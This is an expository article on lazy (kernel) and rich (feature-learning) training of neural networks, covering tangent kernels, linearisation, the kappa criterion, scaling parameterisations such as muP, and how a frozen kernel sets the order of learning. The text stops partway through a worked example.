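# Lazy and rich training of neural networks, and how linearisation changes the order of learning

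## Background: gradient flow, linearisation and the tangent kernel

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes these numbers step by step until the function's outputs match a set of examples. In lazy training (the kernel regime), the parameters move so little relative to their size that the network behaves throughout training like a much simpler model that is linear in its parameters. In rich training (the feature-learning regime), they move far enough to change how the network represents its inputs internally. Both can fit the same examples perfectly. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) introduced the term "lazy" in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* and argued that the phenomenon is not specific to neural networks.

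### Gradient descent and gradient flow

Write f(x; θ) for the output of a model on the input x when its parameters have the values θ, a list of D numbers. The training data are n inputs x₁, …, xₙ with labels y₁, …, yₙ. To keep the formulas short, let the output be a single number. The squared loss measures how badly the model fits:

ℓ(θ) = ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)²

The difference rᵢ = f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ is the residual on example i. Gradient descent starts from some θ₀, usually random, and repeats the update

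θ ← θ − η ∇ℓ(θ)

where ∇ℓ is the vector of slopes of the loss in each parameter and η, the learning rate, sets the step size. Gradient flow is what remains when the steps become infinitely small. The updates merge into a smooth path that solves a differential equation:

dθ/dt = −∇ℓ(θ)

Theorists use gradient flow because differential equations are easier to solve than long sequences of updates, though nobody trains large networks this way. How well it approximates actual training is partly an empirical question. *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that in basic deep learning settings, a smaller step size often changes the path of gradient descent only slightly.

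It is fairly well understood when gradient flow stops approximating gradient descent: the curvature of the loss becomes too large for the step size η. On the one-dimensional loss ½Sx², which has curvature S, each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηS, so if S exceeds 2/η, x flips sign and grows at every step. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian et al., 2024) describes how this affects neural networks. The curvature along the most sharply curved direction of the loss tends to rise during training. Gradient descent follows gradient flow closely until that curvature reaches 2/η, then oscillates and takes a different path. In one of the paper's runs, an image classifier trained with η = 0.01 reached this threshold at around step 2,900. Theorems about gradient flow therefore describe training with small steps, and whether they apply to ordinary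 training has to be checked case by case.

### More parameters than the data require

Fitting N examples exactly, each with q outputs, requires a model's D parameters to satisfy qN equations. An overparameterised model has more parameters than it needs for this, so many parameter settings fit equally well. According to *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025), the settings with zero loss typically form a surface of dimension D − qN.

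The smallest case has two parameters and one constraint, with the loss (1 − θ₁θ₂)². Every point on the curve θ₁θ₂ = 1, such as (1, 1), (2, ½) or (10, 0.1), is a perfect fit. Which one training reaches depends on where it starts and how it moves. From (2.5, 0.41), which is almost on the curve, gradient flow would move the short remaining distance and stop. In a simulation in *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks*, gradient descent with a large step instead jumps away from that stretch of the curve, where the loss is too sharply curved for the step size, and settles on a flatter one.

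When so many solutions fit the training data perfectly, low training error does not indicate how good a solution is. *Fit without fear* (2021) treats the statistical question as one of inductive bias, meaning whatever makes some solutions preferable to others that fit equally well. The part of this bias that comes from the training method, without any explicit penalty on the parameters, is called implicit bias. Lazy and rich training can differ in implicit bias even with the same architecture and dataset.

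Counting parameters is a crude test of whether a model is overparameterised. The model (a + b)x has two parameters but only one degree of freedom, their sum, so it cannot fit two arbitrary examples. Chizat and colleagues instead use the rank of the matrix of derivatives of all training outputs with respect to all parameters, evaluated at the start of training. This rank is the effective number of parameters near the starting point, and the model is overparameterised if the rank equals the number of training outputs.

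Whether a network is overparameterised also depends on the data. *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) cites two language models: LLaMA3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and OLMo3-7B, which was pretrained on 6 trillion. That is roughly 1,900 and 860 tokens per parameter, so by a simple count neither model is overparameterised during pretraining. The same model becomes heavily overparameterised when fine-tuned on a few thousand examples.

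### Linear in the parameters, linear in the inputs

Any smooth function looks straight from close enough. The linearised model takes this literally, in the space of parameters: it is the first-order Taylor expansion of the network around its starting values θ₀,

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here and below, ∇f means the gradient with respect to the parameters. The first term is the output of the untrained network, which stays fixed during training. In the second term, θ − θ₀ is the change in the parameters since initialisation, and the entries of ∇f(x; θ₀) are fixed features of the input x, one for each parameter. Training the linearised model changes only the weights on these features.

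A small example shows what "linear" does and does not mean here. Let f(x; a, w) = a·tanh(wx), a single neuron with one input, where tanh is an S-shaped curve. Expanding around (a₀, w₀) gives

f_lin = a₀·tanh(w₀x) + (a − a₀)·tanh(w₀x) + (w − w₀)·a₀x·(1 − tanh²(w₀x))

Doubling the displacement of a and w doubles the change in output, so the model is linear in its parameters (strictly, affine, because of the constant first term). As a function of x, it is still a sum of curves. With millions of parameters, the features can be very complicated functions of the input, and a linearised network can fit data that no straight line could.

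The reverse case is the deep linear network, f(x) = W_L ⋯ W₂W₁x, a product of weight matrices with no non-linear function between them. Its output is always a linear function of x, so it can represent nothing that linear regression cannot. The output is not linear in the parameters, however, because they multiply one another. In the one-dimensional version, f = a·b·x, doubling both a and b quadruples the output. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the two simplifications as linearisation in the data and linearisation in the parameters. They are easy to confuse because papers call both "linear". Training a deep linear network is a non-linear process and can be rich, whereas training a linearised network is a linear process even though the network's outputs are non-linear in x.

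At the very start of training, any smooth model follows nearly the same path as its linearised version. Chizat and colleagues use the term lazy training only for the less expected case in which the two paths are still close when training stops. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (µP) regimes*, adds that in a wide network trained this way, the hidden representations, which are the intermediate values the network computes for each input, hardly change.

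### How the outputs move

So far the moving object has been θ. It is often more useful to follow the outputs themselves, and the chain rule is all that this requires. Differentiating the squared loss, gradient flow becomes

dθ/dt = −Σⱼ rⱼ ∇f(xⱼ; θ)

Each training example pushes the parameters along its own gradient, in proportion to its residual. The output on some input x, which need not be in the training set, then changes at the rate

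df(x; θ)/dt = ∇f(x; θ) · dθ/dt = −Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ) rⱼ, where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ) · ∇f(x′; θ)

K is the tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced for neural networks in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. K(x, x′) is the inner product of the model's parameter gradients at the inputs x and x′, which amounts to how far a training step on x′ shifts the output at x. If the two gradients are orthogonal, training on x′ does not change the output at x. If they point in the same direction, correcting the output at x′ also moves the output at x in that direction, which can make it better or worse.

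Collect the n residuals into a vector r and the kernel values between training examples into an n × n matrix K_t, the subscript being a reminder that it depends on the time t. The labels do not move, so the residuals change exactly as the outputs do:

dr/dt = −K_t r

Under gradient flow on the squared loss, the network's outputs change at a rate equal to minus the tangent kernel times the residual r. This equation is exact for any network whose outputs are differentiable in its parameters, whether wide or narrow, lazy or rich. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) gives the version for other losses, in which the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs replaces r. With finite steps, the equation is accurate only to first order in the learning rate.

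Under gradient flow the loss changes at the rate −rᵀK_t r, which is never positive because K_t is a matrix of inner products. The loss stops decreasing only if the residual r lies in the null space of K_t. This n × n matrix has rank at most D, the number of parameters, so it must have a nontrivial null space when D < n. Having enough parameters, in the sense of Chizat and colleagues' rank condition, rules out such a null space at initialisation.

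The equation looks linear in r, but for a general network it is not, because K_t depends on θ and θ is moving. As Jacot and colleagues point out, the squared loss is a convex bowl when viewed as a function of the outputs; the difficulty lies in the way outputs depend on parameters. Linearising the model removes it. The gradient of f_lin is ∇f(x; θ₀) whatever the current θ, so its kernel keeps its starting value and its residual r̄ obeys

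dr̄/dt = −K₀ r̄

Linearising a network is the same as freezing its tangent kernel. *Tight conditions for when the NTK approximation is valid* (2023) derives the two equations together, and they differ only in that the linearised one has K₀ in place of K_t. *On the linearity of large non-linear models* (2020) notes that a model has a constant tangent kernel if and only if it is linear in its parameters.

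The model f = abx shows how much this can matter. Its gradient in (a, b) is (bx, ax), so K(x, x′) = (a² + b²)xx′. Suppose there is one training example, x = 1 with label 1, and training starts at a = b = 0.1, where the kernel is 0.02. Under gradient flow a and b grow together until both equal 1, and the kernel grows a hundredfold to 2. In the linearised model the kernel stays at 0.02. That model also reaches the label, but only when a = b = 5.05, which is so far from the starting point that the Taylor expansion is no longer accurate. The original model would output about 25.5 at those parameter values.

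If the same model starts at a = 10, b = 0 instead, the output is again near zero at first (here exactly zero), but b only has to move to about 0.1 to fit the example. The kernel goes from 100 to about 100.02, and the two versions are nearly indistinguishable throughout. The next section covers what separates these cases in general.

### Directions

With more than one training example, the equation for r couples the residuals to each other, but the eigenvectors of the matrix K let us uncouple them. An eigenvector of K is a vector u that K scales without turning, so Ku = λu, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. A tangent kernel matrix is symmetric, so it has n eigenvectors at right angles to one another, and any residual vector is a sum of pieces along them.

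The residuals of two training examples can be plotted as a point in the plane, with the error on the first example on the horizontal axis and the error on the second on the vertical axis. A perfect fit is the origin. If the kernel is 2 between each example and itself and 1 between the two, its eigenvectors are the diagonals (1, 1), where the two errors are equal, and (1, −1), where they are opposite. Their eigenvalues are 3 and 1. A point on either diagonal moves straight towards the origin, and its distance shrinks at three times the rate on the first. A point anywhere else follows a curve. From (1, 0), where the model is wrong on the first example and right on the second, the point initially moves left and down, so training worsens the second output while it improves the first, and the second recovers later. This happens because the error has a component along each diagonal, and the two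 components shrink independently at different rates.

Each such independent component is a direction, or mode, of the learning problem. The inputs have directions too, and the singular value decomposition finds them. Stack the inputs as the rows of a matrix X. In the notation of George, Lajoie and Baratin (2022), in *Lazy vs hasty*, the decomposition is

X = Σ_λ √μ_λ u_λ v_λᵀ

where λ now merely numbers the directions. If the inputs are points in the plane, scattered around the origin in the shape of a cigar, v₁ points along the cigar and v₂ across it. The singular values √μ₁ and √μ₂ measure how widely the points spread each way, and u₁ lists where each example sits along the long axis. For plain linear regression, f = θ · x, the gradient in θ is x itself, the tangent kernel matrix is XXᵀ, and its eigenvectors are exactly the u_λ, with eigenvalues μ_λ.

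Inputs can vary a lot along a direction that is of little use for predicting the labels. For example, photographs vary a great deal in overall brightness, but brightness hardly predicts whether a picture shows a cat or a dog. The input–label correlation of a direction, √μ_λ (u_λ · y), is large if the inputs vary a lot along the direction and the labels vary with them. The kernel of the linear regression above depends only on X, so the labels do not affect its eigenvalues. The same is true of any kernel fixed before training begins.

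If the tangent kernel changes during training, the labels can influence it, because the residuals drive the parameters and the parameters determine the kernel. Its eigenvalues can grow in some directions and stay small in others, and its eigenvectors can rotate. How does freezing the kernel change the order in which a model learns its directions, how fast it learns them, and the solution it reaches?

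## What makes training lazy or rich

Each change to a model's parameters moves its outputs and alters the gradients that make up the tangent kernel. If the outputs reach the labels before the gradients have changed much, the model follows nearly the same path as its linearised version until training stops. Chizat and colleagues define lazy training by this closeness between the two paths.

The definition applies to a training run, not to an architecture alone. Whether a run is lazy or rich also depends on the starting weights, the scale of the outputs, the labels and the stopping time.

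### The κ criterion

Chizat and colleagues get a test for laziness from a single step of gradient descent. Write w for the parameters and h(w) for the list of the model's outputs on the training inputs. Dh is the matrix of first derivatives of these outputs, so the tangent kernel matrix is Dh·Dhᵀ. D²h collects the second derivatives, which say how fast Dh changes as w moves. The loss is F(w) = ½‖h(w) − y*‖², where y* is the list of labels. After one small step w₁ = w₀ − η∇F(w₀),

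- the loss falls by a fraction of about η‖∇F‖² / F;
- the derivative Dh changes by a fraction of at most η‖∇F‖ · ‖D²h‖ / ‖Dh‖.

Training is lazy if the loss falls by a much larger fraction than the derivative changes. Cancelling η‖∇F‖ from both expressions leaves the condition ‖∇F‖/F ≫ ‖D²h‖/‖Dh‖. For the squared loss, ∇F = Dhᵀ(h − y*), whose size is roughly ‖Dh‖ · ‖h − y*‖. Putting this in and ignoring a factor of 2 gives

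κ = ‖h(w₀) − y*‖ · ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖² ≪ 1

κ is small if the outputs start close to the labels, if they respond strongly to the parameters, or if that response is nearly constant as the parameters change.

For the model f = abx from the previous section, with one example at x = 1 and label 1, ‖Dh‖² = a² + b² and ‖D²h‖ = 1, so κ = |ab − 1| / (a² + b²). Starting at a = b = 0.1 gives κ ≈ 50, and the kernel grew a hundredfold. Starting at a = 10, b = 0 gives κ = 0.01, and the kernel hardly changed.

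An even smaller model, h(w) = ½(w² − w₀²), has a single parameter w and target 1. Its output starts at 0, its derivative is w, its second derivative is 1, and its kernel is w², so κ = 1/w₀². Fitting the target requires w² = w₀² + 2, while the linearised model h̄ = w₀(w − w₀) reaches the target at w = w₀ + 1/w₀.

| | w₀ = 10 | w₀ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| κ | 0.01 | 100 |
| Final weight | 10.0995 | 1.418 |
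| Kernel, start to end | 100 to 102 | 0.01 to 2.01 |
| Final weight of the linearised model | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| Output of the original model at that weight | 1.005 | 51 |

With w₀ = 10, the weight moves by 1% and the original and linearised models behave almost identically. With w₀ = 0.1, the kernel grows about 200-fold. Under gradient flow, the original model then gets halfway to the target at time 2.6, and the linearised model at time 69.

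A small κ is sufficient for lazy training, but it isn't necessary. For example, the model h = v + 500u², trained from u = v = 0 with target 1, has a second derivative of 1,000 in u, so κ = 1,000. But the slope in u is zero at the start, so training never changes u, the only direction with large curvature, and v moves to 1 exactly as it would in the linearised model. A model that is already linear in its parameters, such as linear regression, has D²h = 0 and equals its own linearisation, so its training is always lazy, however far its weights move.

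### The output multiplier

Multiplying a model's outputs by a constant α multiplies both Dh and D²h by α. Since Dh enters κ squared,

κ(αh) = (1/α) · ‖αh(w₀) − y*‖ · ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖²

If the starting output αh(w₀) stays bounded, a large α makes κ as small as we like. The simplest way to keep it bounded is to make it zero. Chizat and colleagues subtract the untrained network's output in their deep networks, and in small ones they pair each neuron with a copy whose output starts with the opposite sign.

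Raising α alone would also make training faster by a factor of α², because the kernel of αh is α² times the kernel of h. Dividing the loss, or equivalently the learning rate, by α² cancels this. George and colleagues therefore train

f_α(x) = f(x; θ₀) + α · (f(x; θ) − f(x; θ₀))

with learning rate η/α². Parameter steps are then 1/α times their usual size, while the output changes by about as much per step as before. That's the whole trick: each parameter travels a shorter distance, and the multiplier makes up for it.

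Chizat and colleagues prove several theorems about gradient flow with this scaling. The simplest one assumes that the output starts at zero and that training lasts for a fixed time. As α grows,

- the parameters move by order 1/α;
- the parameters of the original and linearised models differ by order 1/α²;
- their outputs differ by order 1/α.

The one-parameter model illustrates the first two rates. With w₀ = 1 and the output multiplied by α = 10, the final weight is 1.0954, compared with 1.1 in the linearised model. With α = 100, the final weights are 1.00995 and 1.01. Increasing α tenfold therefore reduces the weight's movement to about a tenth and the gap between the two final weights to about a hundredth.

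This theorem doesn't require a convex loss, but its constants can grow exponentially with the training time. For the squared loss, a sharper bound shows that after K iterations' worth of gradient flow, the two models' outputs differ by at most about K²κ times the initial error. (The exact bound uses the largest slopes and curvatures near the starting point, rather than their values at that point.) With κ = 0.01, the bound is as large as the initial error after ten iterations, so it is weak for long runs unless κ is tiny.

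Chizat and colleagues prove bounds that hold for all time by also assuming that the loss is strongly convex in the outputs, as the squared loss is, and that the model is overparameterised in the sense of their rank condition. Then, for large enough α, training converges exponentially fast to a perfect fit, and the parameters and outputs stay as close to the start and to the linearised path as in the finite-time theorem, up to a factor of log α in the gap between the parameters. The required α depends on the weakest direction of the kernel, and in their condition it scales with the inverse cube of the smallest singular value of Dh. If the smallest kernel eigenvalue is 100 times smaller, with the other constants unchanged, the required α is 1,000 times larger. The formula for κ contains no such term, because its derivation treats the residual as if it lay along the strongest direction.

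Without overparameterisation, training with a large α still converges exponentially fast, but in general only to a local minimum. Parameters further from the initialisation might fit better, but lazy training doesn't reach them.

These theorems all assume that the model is differentiable and that its derivative changes smoothly. Rectified linear units (ReLUs) output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, so they have a kink at zero. The theorems therefore don't cover ReLU networks, for which the paper's evidence is experimental.

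### The initialisation scale

A model is homogeneous of degree D if multiplying all its parameters by a constant c multiplies its output by cᴰ. ReLU networks with D layers and no bias terms have this property, as do deep linear networks with D layers. For such models, starting from weights c times as large is equivalent to multiplying the output by cᴰ. The one-parameter model has D = 2, so starting at w₀ = 10 gives the same κ as starting at w₀ = 1 with α = 100.

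*Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) uses the initialisation scale σ₀ to control whether training is lazy or rich. In a model with D layers, the tangent kernel at the start of training is proportional to σ₀ to the power 2(D − 1), so doubling the starting weights multiplies the kernel by 4 in a two-layer model and by 64 in a four-layer one. A large σ₀ makes training lazy at any width, and the paper calls the limit of small σ₀ the rich limit.

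The condition on the starting output matters. If the model f = abx starts at a = b = 10, its output is 100 instead of the desired 1, and κ ≈ 0.5 despite the large weights. Gradient flow brings a and b down to 1 and the kernel falls from 200 to 2, so training is not lazy. Larger weights make the gradients larger, but they also make the starting output larger, and the larger gradients don't make training lazy if it first has to undo that output.

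The scale of the labels also affects whether training is lazy. If the output starts at zero, multiplying every label by 100 multiplies κ by 100 and exactly cancels a multiplier of α = 100. So a statement such as "this network is lazy at α = 30" only makes sense for labels of a given size.

### Width

Much early work attributed the lazy regime to width, the number of neurons per layer. Jacot and colleagues showed that a network's tangent kernel stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers. Chizat and colleagues argue that the cause is a choice of scale implicit in this limit.

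They take a two-layer network with m neurons, whose output is a sum of m terms times a prefactor c. Each neuron has its own parameters, drawn independently at random, and its average output over this draw is zero. The ingredients of κ then scale as follows:

- The starting output is of order c√m, because random positive and negative terms mostly cancel.
- ‖Dh‖² is of order c²m, because every neuron adds to the kernel and these contributions don't cancel.
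- ‖D²h‖ is of order c, whatever the width. No two neurons share parameters, so the second derivative splits into separate blocks, and its norm is that of the largest block.

Taking labels of order 1, this gives

κ ≲ 1/√m + 1/(cm)

With c = 1/√m, both terms shrink as the network widens, and training becomes lazy. With c = 1/m, the second term is 1 at every width, so widening the network does not make training lazy.

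The prefactor c determines how far each neuron must move. Suppose m = 10,000, the output has to change by 1, and the neurons all push it the same way. If c = 1/100, each neuron's contribution, before scaling by c, has to change by only 0.01. If c = 1/10,000, it has to change by 1, as much as its starting size. The smaller prefactor also makes the gradients smaller, so people who train such networks raise the learning rate in proportion to m.

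The prefactor 1/m leads to the mean-field limit. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, describe the network in this limit by a density ρ(a, w), which gives the proportion of neurons with output weight a and input weights w. The network's output is an average over this density, f(x) = ∫ a σ(w·x) ρ(a, w) da dw, where σ is the non-linear function that each neuron applies. Gradient flow moves the density according to

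∂ρ/∂t = ∇ · (ρ ∇Ψ)

Here Ψ is a potential that depends on ρ. Each neuron moves down the gradient of Ψ, and Ψ changes as the neurons move. Nothing in this equation keeps the neurons near their starting positions, so the features can change by an amount that doesn't vanish as the width grows.

Width and initialisation scale can also have opposing effects. In a matrix factorisation model, Woodworth and colleagues found that increasing the width can lead to the kernel regime even if the initial scale shrinks to zero, as long as it shrinks slowly enough.

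### The maximal-update parameterisation and the richness γ

Each layer of a deep network has its own starting weights and learning rate, so there are many scales to set. Karkada works out how many can be chosen freely in a three-layer linear network of width n. There are nine quantities: for each layer, a starting scale, a multiplier on its gradient, and the size of the change in its output during a step. For training to be sensible, Karkada requires that the final output change by an amount that doesn't depend on the width, that every layer's change help to reduce the loss, and that no layer be effectively frozen. These requirements give six constraints, which leave three free choices. Two are used to keep the hidden values at a normal size. The third is the size of the change in the hidden representations, which Karkada writes as n^r, with r between 0 and ½.

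A hidden representation with n values of order 1 has a length of about √n, which is 100 when n = 10,000. With r = 0, a training step changes the representation by a length of order 1, or about 1%. With r = ½, the change has a length of order 100, comparable to the whole representation. The r = 0 end is the lazy regime of the tangent kernel limit, and the r = ½ end is the maximal-update parameterisation, usually written µP.

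The larger the changes in the hidden representation, the smaller the starting output has to be. The last layer's weights produce the starting output and also carry those changes through to the output. If the representation changes grow as n^r while the output change stays of order 1, these weights must shrink as 1/n^r, and the starting output shrinks with them. This fits Chizat and colleagues' account, in which scaling the output down makes training rich.

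Yang and Hu introduced the maximal update parametrization (µP) in 2021. It lets every layer learn features, and it is maximal because scaling any layer up further would make that layer's values diverge as the width grows (*Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit*, 2021). For networks with one hidden layer, µP reduces to the mean-field limit (*Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, 2026).

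In practice, µP is a set of rules for changing a network's settings as it gets wider. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) gives a version for AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter. If the width goes from 512 to 4,096, a factor of 8, the rules divide the starting variance and the learning rate of the hidden weights by 8, and divide the network's final output by 8. The first layer keeps its settings. The aim is to keep hidden values, gradients and updates at a constant size throughout training, so that the best learning rate for a small network also works well for a large one. Lavie and colleagues report that a network of width around 500 is often enough for this, but there's no guarantee of finding the best settings.

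Even at µP, one number remains free. Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, divide the output of a µP network by a constant γ, the richness. In terms of the output multiplier for the tangent kernel parameterisation, this is

α = 1/(γ√N)

where N is the width, together with a learning rate multiplied by N. Setting α = 1 corresponds to γ = 1/√N. That explains why ordinary tangent kernel scaling gets lazier with width: a network of width 100 has γ = 0.1, and one of width 10,000 has γ = 0.01. Holding γ fixed instead keeps the amount of feature learning the same at every width.

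Atanasov and colleagues trained fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers with γ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵, searching for a workable learning rate at each value. They distinguish three ranges:

- **Lazy, γ ≪ 1.** The best learning rate is proportional to γ², which is the division by α² again. Networks with different but sufficiently small γ have the same loss curves, so they have reached the limit. This was the first time anyone had shown transformer-based networks on large datasets doing so.
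- **Rich, γ ≈ 1.** The features change substantially.
- **Ultra-rich, γ ≫ 1.** The largest stable learning rate grows only as γ^(2/L), where L is the number of weight matrices, and the loss often stays flat for a long time before it drops.

At large γ, there's a limit to how rich a training run can be. Changing the hidden values appreciably within T steps requires a learning rate at least of order γ/T. In a network with four weight matrices, the largest stable rate is of order √γ. These rates are equal when γ is about T², ignoring constants, and above that no stable learning rate is large enough.

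The step size can also put a run outside the scope of the theorems for large α. At small γ, Atanasov and colleagues saw the loss rise sharply early in training and then fall again when the learning rate was slightly too large for stable training. Under gradient flow, the loss never rises.

### Small lazy networks and infinitely wide rich ones

"Wide" and "lazy" don't mean the same thing, though people sometimes use them as if they did. The one-parameter model is a counterexample, and there are less artificial ones. Chizat and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 20 hidden neurons on 15 points in the plane, labelled by a "teacher" network with three neurons. When the starting weights were large, they moved only slightly as the network fitted the points. When the starting weights were small, the neurons moved further and lined up with the teacher's three directions. Simon and colleagues reproduced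 the contrast at a width of 200 by changing only the output multiplier α, with α = 0.1 giving rich training and α = 30 giving lazy training.

Infinitely wide networks learn features in the mean-field limit and under µP because the output scale shrinks quickly enough as the width grows.

Width alone doesn't make real-world networks lazy. Standard initialisation leads to the lazy regime at infinite width if the steps are small, but real networks have finite width and often train with large steps. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* points out that networks with this initialisation do learn features in practice.

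Weight movement is easy to measure, but small movement doesn't show that a network was lazy. Karkada's derivation shows why. The gradient update to a layer's weight matrix is the outer product of the gradient at the layer's output and the layer's input, so the update is concentrated on one pattern of input.

A very wide network can thoroughly change its features even when its relative weight changes are tiny. For example, a weight matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns and random entries of typical size 0.01 has a Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) of about 100. Multiplying it by an input of length 100 gives an output of length about 100. Adding an outer product of norm 1 that lines up with this input changes the weights by only 1%, but it adds a vector of length 100 to the output, as large as the original output. The small update has such a large effect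 because it acts entirely on one input direction, while the random weights spread their effect over all 10,000.

Some papers nevertheless define the lazy regime by weight movement. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026) calls a network with m neurons lazy as long as no neuron's weights have moved by more than 1/√m. This is convenient for a proof about when neurons leave their starting region, but it would be wrong as a general definition. For example, suppose a two-layer linear network has one input, 100 neurons and every weight starting at 0.01. To fit a label of 1 at x = 1, each weight grows to 0.1. Each has moved by 0.09, which is below the threshold of 0.1, so the network counts as lazy under this definition even though its tangent kernel has grown from 0.02 to 2.

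Large weight movement doesn't prove that training was rich either, as linear regression shows.

### Measuring the regime

Weight movement is an unreliable measure, so researchers compare what the network computes before and after training. George and colleagues track three quantities that each start at 1.

*Tangent kernel alignment* compares the current kernel matrix with the starting one:

KA(K_t, K₀) = Tr[K_t K₀] / (‖K_t‖ · ‖K₀‖)

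Each norm is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries, so the alignment is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices. For example, if training raised the smaller eigenvalue of the earlier two-example kernel from 1 to 9 and left the other at 3, the alignment would be (3·3 + 9·1)/(√10 · √90) = 0.6.

*Representation alignment* applies the same formula to the inner products between the network's last hidden-layer representations of the training examples. *Sign similarity* is the share of ReLUs that are in the same state, on or off, as at the start of training. Chizat and colleagues use a similar measure, which they call the stability of activations.

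George and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. With α = 100, all three quantities stayed close to 1 throughout training, while with α = 1 they fell steadily. This is good evidence that α = 100 was large enough for lazy training in that experiment. Any claim that a run is lazy should come with this kind of check, because the α required depends on the network and the labels.

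None of the three measures detects growth that leaves the shape of the kernel unchanged. Suppose a ReLU neuron computes a·max(bx, 0) on positive inputs, starting from a = b = 0.1 and ending at a = b = 1. Its tangent kernel is (a² + b²)xx′, which grows a hundredfold without changing direction, so the kernel alignment stays at exactly 1. The hidden representation bx also changes only in scale, and the ReLU never switches off. All three measures would therefore have the values expected of perfectly lazy training, even though the run is very far from its linearisation. In a large network, growth usually comes with a change of direction as well, but it is safer to track the kernel's size too, or to train the linearised model alongside the network and compare their outputs.

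### Are two categories enough?

Lazy training has a precise definition and theorems about it, while "rich" describes any training that isn't lazy. Simon and colleagues note that researchers still dispute what feature learning is, and agree only that, at a minimum, the network's hidden activations for a given input must change during training. They can change in many ways, some more useful than others.

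Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, argue that this makes the two labels too coarse. They propose looking at the geometry of the hidden representations. In a classification task, the representations of all the cat pictures form one cloud of points, those of the dog pictures another, and so on. Learning useful features should make these clouds easier to separate. The paper measures how separable they are with manifold capacity, which is roughly the number of classes divided by the number of dimensions a random projection must keep for a flat boundary to separate the clouds.

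Capacity depends on the shape of the clouds, approximately as

capacity ≈ (1 + 1/R²) / D

where R is the radius of a cloud relative to the distance of its centre from the origin, and D is its effective dimension. There is more than one way to raise it. A network with R = 1 and D = 10 has a capacity of 0.2. Shrinking R to ½ raises this to 0.5, and so does shrinking D to 4. Both networks have learned features, and a one-dimensional scale from lazy to rich would put them in the same place even though their representations look different.

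Chou and colleagues found that in two-layer networks on synthetic clouds, moving from lazy to moderately rich training reduced both the radius and the dimension. Richer training still reduced the dimension further but increased the radius again. In a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, they identified four successive stages in the geometry, even though training and test accuracy levelled off early.

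Chou and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process inputs over time and feed their own state back in, on simple decision tasks from neuroscience. Some networks started with low-rank connection matrices, which contain only a few independent patterns of connection, and others started with high-rank ones. Measured by how much they changed, the low-rank networks trained more richly, but both kinds ended with about the same capacity. The high-rank networks had more task-relevant structure to begin with and needed to change less. A measure that only compares a network before and after training misses this initial advantage. Chou and colleagues call such a start "wealthy", as opposed to "poor", and treat this as a separate axis from lazy and rich.

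The evidence that capacity is a better measure of richness is narrower than the argument for more categories. Chou and colleagues treat the output scale as the true degree of richness and show that capacity tracks it more clearly than weight change or the alignment of kernels with the labels. They also prove that capacity rises with the learning rate in a two-layer network after one gradient step. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reports that the critical dimension, defined as 2 divided by the capacity, puts five levels of richness in the right order throughout training. But this reproduces the experiment on synthetic clouds with essentially the same quantity, so it adds little independent support. Capacity also concerns the separation of classes, so it is less informative about regression problems or features that change in ways unrelated to the labels.

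One network can also be in both regimes at once, which is another reason to doubt a simple dichotomy. *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* (2026) studies how training changes the spectrum of a network's representations, that is, how much they vary along each of their independent directions. When γ is small enough, the whole spectrum keeps nearly its original form, which the paper calls lazy. The value of γ below which this happens rises with the starting scales of both layers. If the second layer starts much larger than the first and γ lies in an intermediate range, some parts of the spectrum keep their original form while others change.

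The sharpness of the boundary depends on the model. In Karkada's analysis, the transition is smooth at any finite width and becomes a jump only at infinite width, where every r below ½ is lazy. Huang and Deng are more cautious about comparing it to a phase transition in physics. In some models the neurons specialise in a way that resembles one, but no general result establishes a sharp transition. The useful question for a network of ordinary size is therefore how far its kernel has changed, and along which directions.

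## The order of learning when the model is linearised

If the tangent kernel hardly changes, training has an exact solution. The residual r̄ of the linearised model obeys dr̄/dt = −K₀r̄, where K₀ is the kernel matrix at the start. Write u₁, u₂, … for its eigenvectors and λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … for their eigenvalues. The inner product of both sides with u_k gives a separate equation for each direction, and its solution is

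u_k · r̄(t) = exp(−λ_k t) · (u_k · r̄(0))

Jacot and colleagues derived this solution for infinitely wide networks. The labels enter only through r̄(0) and don't affect the eigenvalues, so the speeds and order of learning don't depend on the labels.

The residual along direction k falls by 99% in time ln(100)/λ_k, or about 4.6/λ_k. Directions with eigenvalues 10, 1 and 0.1 therefore take 0.46, 4.6 and 46 units of time. The model never learns a direction whose eigenvalue is zero.

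### What the labels change

Suppose the untrained network outputs zero, so that r̄(0) = −y. The loss is then

ℓ(t) = ½ Σ_k (u_k · y)² exp(−2λ_k t)

The factor (u_k · y)² is the amount of loss that direction k carries, and the exponential is how fast that loss disappears. Here is the effect of three sets of labels on the same kernel, with eigenvalues 10, 1 and 0.1:

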